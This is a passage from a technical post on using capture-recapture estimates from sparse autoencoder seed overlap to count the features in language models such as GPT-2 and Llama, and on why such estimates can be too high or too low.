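The estimate is too high because the formula treats each unmatched latent as a feature that the other seed missed. Here, the 15 unmatched latents are failed fits to features that both seeds had latents for. The error is only 18% because most of the features are easy to recover. If all 100 features reappeared in the other seed only a quarter of the time, the estimate would be 400.

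Ecologists face a similar problem when marks fall off and they fail to recognize an animal they have already caught. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, notes that linking individuals across lists is imperfect even when the individuals are people. The problem is worse for SAEs because some latents are blends or duplicates and don't correspond to any single feature.

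The formula also assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) shows that the estimate can be far too low when some individuals are much easier to catch than others. Suppose a model has 10,000 common features that every seed finds and a million rare ones that each seed has a 1% chance of finding. Each SAE would then have about 20,000 latents, and about 10,100 of them would match. The formula would give roughly 40,000 features, but the true number is 1,010,000.

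The assumption of equal chances clearly does not hold for real SAEs, as Paulo and Belrose showed by comparing nine seeds. The two peaks in Gerasimov and colleagues' results show more directly that the chances are unequal.

Correcting the count with the latents' reappearance probabilities makes the planted estimate worse. In principle, if latent i has a probability pᵢ of being found, counting it 1/pᵢ times gives the right total on average, because a feature found in only one of ten runs counts as ten when it appears. Here, the correction gives the most weight to the latents that match the planted features worst, so the estimate becomes 80 + 20 × 4 = 160 features.

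On GPT-2, the simple formula gives about 21,800 features (16,384/0.75). With the correction, each of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents would count as at least 20 features, so that group alone would contribute more than 32,000. The total would depend mainly on whether the unstable latents are real features, and we can't tell that from the overlap.

The estimate also changes with the width of the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports overlap between seeds at three widths on the same embedding model:

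| Width | Seed overlap | Estimated number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | about 560 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | about 4,700 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | about 60,000 |

Every row uses the same model, but the estimate grows more than a hundredfold and never exceeds twice the width. This could happen if narrow SAEs mostly find the same common features. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that SAEs with 512 latents had found nearly all the features.

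Training time also affects the estimated number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the overlap was about 20% after 200 million activations, which would imply about 83,000 features. After many passes over a small sample, the overlap was only 0.0037%, which would imply hundreds of millions.

Unequal chances lower the estimate, while unrecognized matches and spurious latents raise it. The figure of 437,000 for Llama could therefore be too high or too low.
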